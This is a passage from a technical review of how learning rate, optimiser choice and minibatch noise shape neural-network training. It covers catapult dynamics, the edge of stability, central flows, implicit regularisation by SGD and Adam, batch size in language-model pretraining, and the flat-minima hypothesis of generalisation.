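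For deeper networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues took λ to be the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how the outputs on different training examples respond to changes in the weights. In wide networks, this eigenvalue is close to the sharpness. The lower boundary, 2/λ₀, matched their experiments on a fully connected network for handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. The upper boundary did not hold for networks of rectified linear units, which kept training up to about 12/λ₀. The researchers suggest that these units may provide another way for the curvature to fall. The initial rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps, so it would not show up in a loss recorded once per epoch.

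Most of those experiments used minibatches, but one applied full-batch gradient descent to 512 handwritten digits, and test accuracy was highest at learning rates above 2/λ₀ and near the maximum. Comparing learning rates after the same number of steps can be unfair to small ones, which cover less distance. When Lewkowycz and colleagues held η times the number of steps fixed, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did about equally well at every learning rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy was unrelated to the curvature. The Wide ResNet still did best in the catapult range after they lowered every run to the same final learning rate.

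They used squared loss throughout. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the analysis to classification with logistic and exponential losses. In that setting, whether a catapult occurs depends on how separable the data are.

### The edge of stability

A catapult needs a starting point that is too sharp for the learning rate. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that networks that start in a flat region usually reach the sharpness threshold of 2/η later in training. In their experiments with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening.

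One of their examples was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, farther each time. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss much, and then the loss jumped. On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged. Instead, training entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the loss resumed its fall, with frequent short rises, and the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above for the rest of training.

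To check that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness, they lowered the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run. The sharpness started to climb at once and stopped when it reached the new threshold of 300.

Engineers could avoid the regime by choosing a small enough learning rate, but training would take many more steps. In a numerical approximation of gradient flow for a VGG network (a standard image classifier) on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

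The pattern held for convolutional networks, networks with batch normalisation and a transformer trained on text. But sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so some runs may never reach the threshold. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically drops at the end of training, because the loss becomes nearly flat once the network classifies every example by a wide margin. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why progressive sharpening happens, and they did not claim that low sharpness improves generalisation. The exact value 2/η applies only to training without minibatches.

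Training settled permanently in the two-weight example once the fit was flat enough, but in these networks the remaining loss keeps pushing the sharpness up, and oscillation repeatedly brings it back down. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the edge of stability as an endless series of very small catapults.

### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot explain how the curvature falls. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) gives an explanation that requires one more term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x from a central point w̄, along the steepest direction e. Write S for the sharpness at w̄. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

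∇L(w̄ + xe) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS e + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The middle term drives the oscillation and changes sign whenever x does. The last term is proportional to x² times the gradient of the sharpness S, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. A descent step subtracts this term, so each swing includes a small step towards lower sharpness, of size ½ηx² times the slope of S.

This creates a feedback loop. When the sharpness exceeds the threshold 2/η, the swings grow and reduce the sharpness more strongly, until it falls below the threshold and the swings shrink. Progressive sharpening then raises it again. In the loss ½(uv − 1)², the last term reduces u² − v² by a fraction 2ηx² per step. At the threshold, this fraction equals η²r², as in the exact rule.

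### The central flow

Predicting each swing is difficult, especially when several eigenvalues have reached the threshold and their oscillations interact. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. Over many swings the middle term in the expansion cancels, while the last one does not. If σ² is the average of x², and time now counts steps, the centre of the oscillation moves according to

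dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value cancels the upward push from progressive sharpening:

σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

Substituting this into the equation removes the part of ∇L that points along ∇S, so the weights move downhill only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged. If gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the weights follow gradient flow. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix replaces σ² and keeps all of them from rising further.

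The researchers tested the central flow on a small vision transformer, among other networks. There, the sharpness reached 2/η at around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights, whereas ordinary gradient flow drifted steadily away from them. The calculated σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillation, which is a stricter test because the researchers had not fitted σ² to the data.

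The central flow also explains how training makes progress while the loss repeatedly rises. The loss never increases along this flow, but the loss measured during training is higher by about σ²/η on average, because the actual weights are on the sides of the valley rather than at the bottom.

In this description, the learning rate η sets both the speed of training and the boundary of the region that training can enter. Until the sharpness reaches that boundary, changing η should alter only the speed. For many of the networks in the 2021 experiments, though not all, runs with different learning rates followed the same path until one of them reached its boundary.

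This leaves a smaller role for the modified loss. Cohen and colleagues found that its penalty made gradient flow only slightly more accurate below the threshold and failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy arises. Barrett and Dherin had reported that adding the gradient penalty explicitly raised the test accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Such a penalty can therefore be useful, but an explicit one can be much stronger than the one gradient descent supplies. For networks like these, the evidence suggests that the learning rate changes the path of full-batch training mainly through the threshold.

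The derivation of the central flow is informal and assumes that training starts in the stable region, so it does not cover an initial catapult. The flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Spikes and other errors were more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

### Derivations and rivals from 2026

In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looked for a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. Letting η shrink to zero makes the threshold 2/η too large to reach, so he instead writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a steep valley, h slopes gently along its floor, and ε is a small number.

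The motion then separates into three timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the feedback loop between swings and sharpness takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the drift approaches the central flow. Berthier describes his results as formal derivations, not theorems. He also assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region, and notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption and make the central flow fail.

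Other researchers have proposed models that follow the feedback loop itself. In Marion (2026), *Edge Flow*, three linked equations describe the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The last of these is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

The swings grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below, so Marion's model does not need to impose this limit separately, whereas the central flow does. The model also reproduces the initial overshoot of the sharpness, which the central flow averages away. It takes less computation than the central flow, which has to find the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian and solve a constrained matrix problem at each step. In its coarsest form, the model takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Marion's derivation leaves out higher-order interactions between the three quantities, and he has not worked out precisely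 when it applies.

Rod flow, another rival, treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and length. Marion objected that the original version did not capture the start of the edge of stability correctly. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, correct an error in it and derive both rod flow and the central flow from a single function of two points:

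L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

If the function's derivative with respect to w is zero, then w′ = w − η∇L(w), so a gradient descent step takes w to w′. If the derivative with respect to w′ is also zero, the next step returns to w. The function is therefore flat where gradient descent stands still or alternates between two positions. Regis and Chewi show that averaging rod flow over the feedback loop gives the central flow. The two models give the same long-run path but differ in how much short-term detail they keep.

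### What changes for Adam

Adam takes a different path from gradient flow even with very small steps. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so in full-batch training all the weights move at nearly the same speed. On the loss ½(uv − 1)² with positive weights, this keeps u − v constant, whereas gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. Which method finds the flatter fit depends on the starting point. From (u, v) = (2, 0.1), gradient flow reaches a fit with sharpness 4.46 and Adam one with sharpness 5.61. From (3, 1), the sharpness is 8.25 for gradient flow and 6 for Adam.

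Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, repeated the backward error analysis for Adam. At each step, Adam keeps a fraction β₁ of its running average of gradients and a fraction β₂ of its running average of squared gradients. When the constant ε in Adam's denominator is small compared with the gradients, the modified loss is

L + (η/2) [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] ‖∇L‖₁

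where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. For the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The penalty is negative, so Adam's finite steps favour steep slopes where those of gradient descent discourage them. The sign changes if β₁ exceeds β₂. If ε is large compared with the gradients, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and the usual penalty on ‖∇L‖² returns.

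Cattaneo and colleagues trained residual networks, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. Settings with a more negative predicted penalty generalised worse. They suggest this may explain reports that Adam generalises less well than SGD. The experiments are consistent with that explanation, but β₁ and β₂ also affect training in other ways, including its stability.

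Adam rescales each weight's steps, so its stability threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. For a single weight with curvature a, this is roughly a/√v, where v is Adam's average squared gradient. Momentum raises the threshold because the gradients alternate in sign during an oscillation and largely cancel in the running average. With β₁ = 0.9, the average retains only a nineteenth of their size, which raises the threshold from 2/η to 38/η. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that the preconditioned sharpness settles at this value in full-batch training with Adam and with several related optimisers.

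This threshold does not limit the ordinary sharpness. If a weight's curvature doubles and √v doubles too, the preconditioned curvature stays the same. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the ordinary sharpness can therefore keep rising during training, and suggests that this is one reason Adam is a forgiving optimiser.

Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that its oscillations still steer it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. Their central flow describes training at the threshold, whereas the approximation behind Cattaneo and colleagues' negative penalty becomes accurate as η shrinks with β₁ and β₂ held fixed, so the two results need not conflict. Regis and Chewi have since derived central flows for Adam and for AdamW, the variant with a separate weight-decay step. In a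 full-batch test of AdamW on a small fully connected network, the flow settled at the correct threshold and followed the weights more closely than a model of training that left out the oscillations.

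## Minibatch noise: what it adds and whether it is needed

Full-batch gradient descent departs from gradient flow because its steps are finite. SGD also departs from it in a second way, through gradient noise.

### Where the noise comes from

Suppose a model with one weight w predicts wx and is trained on two examples, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4. The weight w = 2 fits both. With the loss ½(wx − y)² and e = w − 2, the gradients on the two examples are e and 4e, and the full-batch gradient is their average, 2.5e. The gradient from a minibatch of one example therefore differs from the full-batch gradient by −1.5e or +1.5e. This difference is the gradient noise. It averages to zero, grows with the distance from the solution, and vanishes at w = 2, where both gradients are zero.

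The noise vanishes only because a single weight fits both examples. If the second answer were 6, the loss would be lowest at w = 2.8, where the two gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. They cancel in the full-batch gradient, but SGD on one example at a time keeps moving the weight back and forth.

Corlouer and colleagues derive the same two sources of noise for deep linear networks, one from the network's current error and one from random errors in the labels. The noise along each mode of the target peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, and then dies away. SGD ends at the same values as gradient flow if the labels have no errors, and otherwise keeps fluctuating around those values. The derivation assumes balanced and aligned layers, but experiments without that assumption showed the same pattern.

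### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of the gradient by B. Let Γ be the variance for a single example, added up over all the weights. One step then moves the weights by a random amount with variance η²Γ/B. A lower learning rate needs more steps to cover the same distance, and over a training time T (the learning rate times the number of steps) there are T/η of them, so the variances add up to

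(T/η) · η²Γ/B = TΓ · η/B

Eight steps with η = 0.1 and B = 32 use as many examples as one step with η = 0.8 and B = 256. Both cover about the same distance and accumulate the same variance, 0.0025Γ. The ratio η/B is 0.003125 in both cases.

This calculation assumes that each minibatch is drawn independently. In practice, engineers usually shuffle the training set and go through it once per epoch, so the noise in the minibatch gradients would sum to zero over an epoch if the weights stayed fixed. Some noise remains because the weights change between minibatches.

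### A penalty on minibatch gradients

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated this remainder by extending the backward error analysis of full-batch steps to a whole epoch. They divide the training set into m minibatches with losses L₁, …, L_m. If the learning rate is small, the position of the weights after one epoch, averaged over all possible orders of the minibatches, lies close to the path of gradient flow on the modified loss

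L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ ‖∇L_k(w)‖²

The reasoning resembles the full-batch case. A step on minibatch k changes the gradient that a later minibatch j will produce by −ηH_j∇L_k, where H_j is the Hessian of L_j. Minibatch k comes before j in half of all possible orders, so the average update over an epoch includes half of each term with j ≠ k. Gradient flow on the original loss includes these same halves, plus half of each term with j = k. The penalty cancels the extra j = k terms.

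The mean of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the penalty splits in two:

(η/4) ‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

The first part is the penalty that full-batch gradient descent already has. The second part penalizes the variance of the minibatch gradients. Averaged over random divisions of a large training set, it is approximately ηΓ/(4B). The ratio η/B therefore sets the strength of a systematic push on the weights as well as the size of their random scatter.

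In the one-weight example, the mean squared gradient is (e² + 16e²)/2 = 8.5e², of which 6.25e² comes from the full gradient and 2.25e² from the variance between the examples' gradients. With η = 0.1, gradient flow leaves 0.607 of the initial error after a training time of 0.2. Two full-batch steps leave 0.563, and one step on each example leaves 0.540, in either order. The modified losses predict 0.570 for the full-batch steps and 0.557 for the single-example steps.

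The full-gradient part is zero at every minimum. The variance part can be positive at a minimum where individual examples have different gradients, so it can differ between minima with the same loss. If the network fits every example exactly, the variance part is also zero, so, like the full-batch penalty, it can affect which perfect fit the network reaches only by acting earlier in training.

To test the modified loss, Smith and colleagues trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with minibatches of 32. Test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64, sixteen times the rate that gave the highest training accuracy. They then lowered the learning rate to 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with an adjustable strength in place of η. This raised test accuracy, and the best strength was again 1/64. With the penalty at that strength, training and test accuracy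 were both highest at a learning rate of 1/256, so most of the advantage of large steps had disappeared. Different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when either η/B or the ratio of the explicit penalty's strength to B was held constant.

In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues separated the penalty from the random scatter by replacing each SGD step with n smaller steps on the same minibatch. For a fixed total movement, this leaves the scatter nearly unchanged but divides the penalty by n. On a larger Wide ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, even though training with n = 16 took sixteen times as many updates. This is hard to explain if the benefit comes from random scatter alone. But it does not show that the penalty is responsible, because larger steps also cause catapults and oscillations, which the modified loss leaves out.

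The theory's main weakness is that it requires η times the number of steps per epoch to be small. For CIFAR-10 with B = 32, an epoch has about 1,560 steps, so at the best learning rate this product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme and accept that higher-order terms may matter. Their evidence for the penalty at realistic learning rates therefore comes from the experiments rather than the derivation.

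### Drift along the perfect fits

Once a network fits every example exactly, SGD has no gradient left and stops. Label-noise SGD keeps it moving by adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step. This differs from training on a dataset with some fixed wrong labels, which an overparameterised network can memorise.

The model with two weights that multiply, u and v, shows what happens. Its correct answer is 1, but suppose each step instead uses the label 0 or 2 with equal probability. If r is the error relative to that label, the earlier rule still holds exactly:

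u² − v² ← (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Near the curve of perfect fits, uv = 1, the average of r² is about 1. With η = 0.01, each step therefore shrinks u² − v² by about one part in 10,000, so halving it takes roughly 7,000 steps. Near (2, 0.5), the average distance from the curve halves in 16 steps. The weights therefore reach the curve quickly, jitter around it, and drift slowly along it towards (1, 1). On the way, the sharpness falls from 4.25 to 2. Halving the learning rate makes this drift take four times as many steps.

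The variance penalty explains the direction. For squared loss, an example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output. At a perfect fit, the only error left is the label noise. If the noise has variance s², the penalty becomes

(ηs²/4B) · tr H

where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. The loss on the correct labels is the same everywhere along the curve, so even a very small penalty can determine where the weights drift. In this model only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the trace equals the sharpness. In a larger network, a low trace need not mean that the steepest direction is flat.

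Blanc and colleagues (2020) analysed this kind of regularisation near solutions with zero training error. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves a preference for flat minima, and *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) develops a general framework for the drift. These results all concern how the parameters move after the network has fit the training data, and they require a source of noise that a perfect fit does not remove.

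### One function, many sets of weights

The drift from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) leaves the model's output unchanged, since the output depends only on uv. Noise can therefore change a network's weights without changing what it computes. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in a two-layer linear network trained to return its input, using examples with random errors in the target outputs. Each layer is the identity plus a learned matrix, so setting both matrices to zero would solve the task. The network also solves the task if the first layer multiplies a coordinate by a factor a and the second multiplies it by 1/a.

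If the errors in that coordinate have variance λ, the penalty is proportional to

a² + λ/a²

which is smallest at a = λ^(1/4). A coordinate whose errors have 16 times the variance of another's should therefore receive twice the stretch in the first layer and half in the second. Networks with 16 coordinates closely followed this fourth-root law. Weight decay on the learned matrices pulled the factors towards 1, but at any finite strength the theory leaves them short of it.

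The link between label noise and low curvature depends on whether the noise is equal in all directions. Arditi and colleagues cite a result by Xu and colleagues (2026) that equal noise selects the least sharp solution, whereas unequal noise can select a sharper one. The way the weights are written also affects what SGD learns. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each learned matrix as a product of two matrices, SGD drove the products to zero without any weight decay, although the network could still represent the same functions. Their experiments used small linear models trained at a constant learning rate, apart from one similar observation with rectified linear units. The penalty's predictions were also wrong in some cases where the inputs and the label noise varied along different axes, and the researchers do not yet know when to trust it.

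Symmetry gives a more general explanation. Multiplying u by a number and dividing v by the same number leaves uv unchanged, so gradient flow conserves u² − v². *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that each SGD step multiplies this difference by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to uv. If the steps are not too large, repeated noisy steps bring u² and v² closer together. The effect stops once the model fits the data exactly, because g is then zero.

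Aladrah and colleagues also argue that balanced weights favour products near zero, and hence sparse solutions. The amount of weight space near the balanced lines that corresponds to a product w is proportional to 1/|w|. This implies a preference only if we assume that the product changes much faster than the balance between u and v. They also used the idea in reverse, designing a formula for each coefficient that draws it towards −1 or +1. In simulations, the formula performed about as well as a tuned explicit penalty.

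A related effect concerns inputs that have nothing to do with the answer. In the one-weight example, single-example steps multiplied the error by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and full-batch steps by 0.75² = 0.5625. In general, if two steps shrink a quantity by unequal amounts, the product is smaller than for two equal steps with the same average:

(1 − α + δ)(1 − α − δ) = (1 − α)² − δ²

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, apply this to the first layer of a deep linear network. A first-layer weight attached to an irrelevant input x is multiplied, on average, by

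1 − ηa·E[x²] − (η²/2B) a²c²

at each step, where E[x²] is the average of x² over the data, a measures how strongly the later layers use that unit, and c depends on the fourth powers of the irrelevant inputs. Full-batch training lacks the last term. In both cases the shrinking stops if a reaches zero, which happens when the later layers learn to ignore the unit first. Full-batch training often ends this way, with a network that ignores the irrelevant input overall but still passes it through the first layer. Under SGD, persistent errors in the labels, or a target that the model cannot represent, keep the weights oscillating, and the first-layer weight can go on shrinking to zero. For a simple two-layer network the time this takes is proportional to B/η².

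In experiments on synthetic targets and handwritten digits, Beneventano and colleagues found that networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar losses, but smaller batches left much less weight on irrelevant inputs. The proofs cover linear and diagonal networks. With rectified linear units, some irrelevant weights can grow. Noise also does nothing for an input that is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel of a digit image, because the weights attached to it never receive a gradient. A new image with a mark in that corner would pass through whatever random values they started with. Weight decay removes both kinds of irrelevant weight, and it does so for full-batch training too. (A shortcut is a different case, since it does predict the label in training.)

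### Matching SGD without minibatches

If an explicit term can have the same effect as noise, accurate networks may not need the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match SGD on CIFAR-10 by computing every gradient on all 50,000 training images. They used a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and changed the full-batch procedure in stages:

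| Procedure | Epochs | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, minibatches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| With penalty on blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| With penalty on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

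The longer runs also raised the learning rate gradually, over 400 steps. Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient, here at 0.25, which limits how far a single step can move the weights. The penalty comes from Smith and colleagues and is computed on fixed blocks of images. The last two runs also doubled the learning rate. Doubling it without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%.

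Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 of the 20.3 points between full-batch training and SGD. Most of the original gap was therefore a failure of optimisation. The full-batch run had taken only 300 steps, and training that close to the edge of stability produced sudden spikes in the loss. The penalty closed most of the remaining gap. Adding it to ordinary SGD gave 95.81% accuracy, which differed from SGD alone by no more than the variation between runs. This is consistent with SGD already having much the same effect implicitly.

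These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random, which is another source of noise. When Geiping and colleagues removed this augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, while SGD reached 84.32% at its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning. They also trained on a larger, fixed dataset with ten altered copies of every image, generated in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%, so random changes to the images were not essential either. The same recipe beat SGD on two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet, and came within about half a point of SGD on a VGG network.

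Another comparison separates the effect of random sampling from that of using minibatches. When SGD used the same minibatches in the same order every epoch, with only the flips and crops random, accuracy was still 95.25%. Even the small loss in accuracy seems to have come from batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other images in the minibatch. With a type of normalisation that does not depend on the minibatch, accuracy was 94.44% with a fixed order and 94.55% with reshuffling. The derivation by Smith and colleagues suggests why, since their penalty comes from differences between minibatches and does not require a random order. Running through a fixed set of minibatches forwards and then backwards has the same effect, to the accuracy of that derivation, as averaging over all orders.

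The replacement experiment shows that high accuracy on this task does not require random gradients. It is also evidence that an explicit term can reproduce the practical benefit of SGD. It does not refute the claim that minibatches improve generalisation, because Geiping and colleagues obtained the replacement by copying a bias that theory attributes to minibatches. With longer training and clipping alone, the full-batch network remained nearly two points behind SGD. Equal accuracy also does not show that the two procedures find the same function. Two networks that are each right on 95.7% of validation images can disagree on many of the others, and they could differ more on images from a different source. The replacement also used ten times as many passes through the data, plus additional gradient calculations for the penalty.

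### When each example appears once

The CIFAR-10 experiments all reused the same images hundreds of times. In one-pass training, each minibatch has new examples, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the loss on the whole data source. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared the two by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of five million images resembling CIFAR-10, and a small GPT-2 on C4, a collection of web text. For multi-epoch training, they used subsets of 50,000 images and about 100 million tokens (word fragments).

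In multi-epoch training, large batches reduced the test loss faster at first but then levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. In one-pass training, large batches stayed ahead throughout. The researchers compared runs after equal numbers of steps, so the large-batch runs had seen more data. This comparison tests whether noise itself is beneficial, but it doesn't show which batch size makes the best use of a fixed amount of data. A third experiment, on ImageNet, gave the same result, although it only approximated one-pass training by using ten epochs of randomly altered images.

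Higher loss under noise could mean that SGD went to a worse region, or that it followed the same route less exactly. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the golden path hypothesis. To test it, they raised the batch size of the GPT-2 run from 64 to 512 after 60% of training. The loss dropped sharply and then followed a time-shifted copy of the curve from a run that had used 512 from the start. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers on test data. After the switch, the formerly noisy model was about as close to a low-noise model as two low-noise models with different random starts were to each other.

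This result and the work by Arditi and colleagues can both hold if noise in one-pass training changes a network's internal arrangement but leaves its predictions nearly the same. The networks Arditi and colleagues trained also saw only fresh examples, yet noise determined which weights they ended at. Those weights all computed the same function, and Vyas and colleagues claim a common path only for losses and predictions. They say explicitly that the hypothesis fails for weights, at least in its simple form. The comparison covered test data from the training source, so it doesn't show how the models would behave on other data.

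It was not obvious in advance that minibatch noise would bring no benefit. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, a form of regularisation, could improve one-pass training, even though a network that never sees an example twice cannot memorise the dataset.

### Batch size in language-model pretraining

Vyas and colleagues note that large language models mostly train in this one-pass regime. The engineers who train them usually care about comparisons at equal numbers of tokens. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million active weights on 600 million tokens, with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate and other settings of four optimisers, including SGD and Adam. Every optimiser did best at the smallest batch sizes, and the differences between optimisers grew with batch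 size. At batch size 1, plain SGD without momentum was competitive with Adam.

Earlier studies had found that training with small batches was unstable or gave worse results. Marek and colleagues trace this to Adam's running average of squared gradients, which keeps a fraction β₂ of its previous value at each step. With β₂ = 0.95, the weight of an old gradient halves in about 13.5 steps. At a batch size of 512, those steps cover roughly 6,900 sequences, but at a batch size of 1 they cover fewer than 14, and the average becomes erratic. Keeping the same half-life in tokens at batch size 1 requires β₂ = 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. With that value and no weight decay, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained at batch size 1 reached about the same lowest loss as one trained at 512, and its loss was less sensitive to the learning rate.

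Marek and colleagues include the work of Vyas and colleagues among the studies affected by such choices, so its language experiment may overstate the harm from noise. The two papers' main findings are still compatible. For the same number of tokens, batch size 1 allows 512 times as many steps as batch size 512, and Marek and colleagues attribute the good results of small batches to these extra steps. They suggest that language models stop training far from a minimum, where even a noisy gradient points in a useful direction. Closer to a minimum, the gradient shrinks while the noise may not, so larger batches should become worthwhile.

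This fits a common practice in pretraining, which is to start with small batches and enlarge them later. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, propose that larger batches become useful because gradient noise increases as the weights move away from their starting values. They measured the variance of minibatch gradients in three OLMo2 language models and fitted it with

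G² + b²‖w − w₀‖^a

where w₀ is the starting point and G, b and a are fitted numbers. The exponent a was 0.98 for the model with 100 million weights, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for one billion. They then enlarged the batch as this distance grew. On C4, with models of up to one billion weights, the schedule reached a lower validation loss than either small or large fixed batches for the same number of tokens. It also took less than a tenth as many steps as small-batch training.

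However, Fazla and colleagues measured the variance by moving the weights in random directions without training them. During training, the network's errors also shrink, which reduces the noise in simpler models. The schedule's success supports the practical rule more directly than it supports this explanation. The accompanying theorems bound the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a small average gradient, so they describe how much computation training needs but not which solution it finds.

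## Flat minima and generalisation

A large learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions, and some kinds of gradient noise push the weights towards flatter ones. A popular hypothesis is that this is why networks trained this way do well on new data. The usual argument is that the test loss surface differs slightly from the training loss surface, so their minima lie a little apart. If they are a distance d apart along the steepest direction, the test loss at the training minimum is about ½Sd² above its lowest value, where S is the sharpness. For d = 0.1, this excess is 0.01 when the sharpness is 2 and 0.5 when it is 100.

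### Flatness as a short description

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, based the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better on the number of bits needed to describe a network. At a flat minimum, coarsely rounded weights still fit the data, so the network has a short description. According to the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions generalise better. If each weight wᵢ can vary by Δwᵢ in either direction, the description takes −Σ log₂ Δwᵢ bits, up to a constant. Their definition of a flat minimum also requires all weight vectors in the flat region to compute almost the same function, a condition that measures of curvature leave out.

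They built an algorithm that penalises the length of this message and compared it with ordinary training. In one task, a network with 20 hidden units had to learn from 200 noisy examples whether the first coordinate of a point was positive. Because of the noise, no method could get below 9.27% error. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended an average of 1.22 percentage points above that minimum, and their algorithm ended 0.08 points above it. Their algorithm had switched off all but one hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant second coordinate. Ordinary training was a weak baseline, though, because it ran for 400,000 epochs and kept fitting the mislabelled points.

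### Small and large batches

Nearly two decades later, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the hypothesis to explain why large minibatches often gave less accurate networks. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set at each step. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss L they could find by moving each weight wᵢ by up to 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1), expressed as a percentage of 1 + L.

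| Network and data | Test accuracy (%), small batch | Test accuracy (%), large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
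| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, and in all six pairs the large-batch network was both sharper and less accurate on test data. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large batches let them settle there. When they switched from small to large batches after only a few epochs, training still ended at sharp minima and test accuracy did not improve.

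The experiment varied the batch size, so it cannot show that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. In a side result, data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap, but the large-batch solutions stayed relatively sharp, which suggests that sharpness did not cause the loss.

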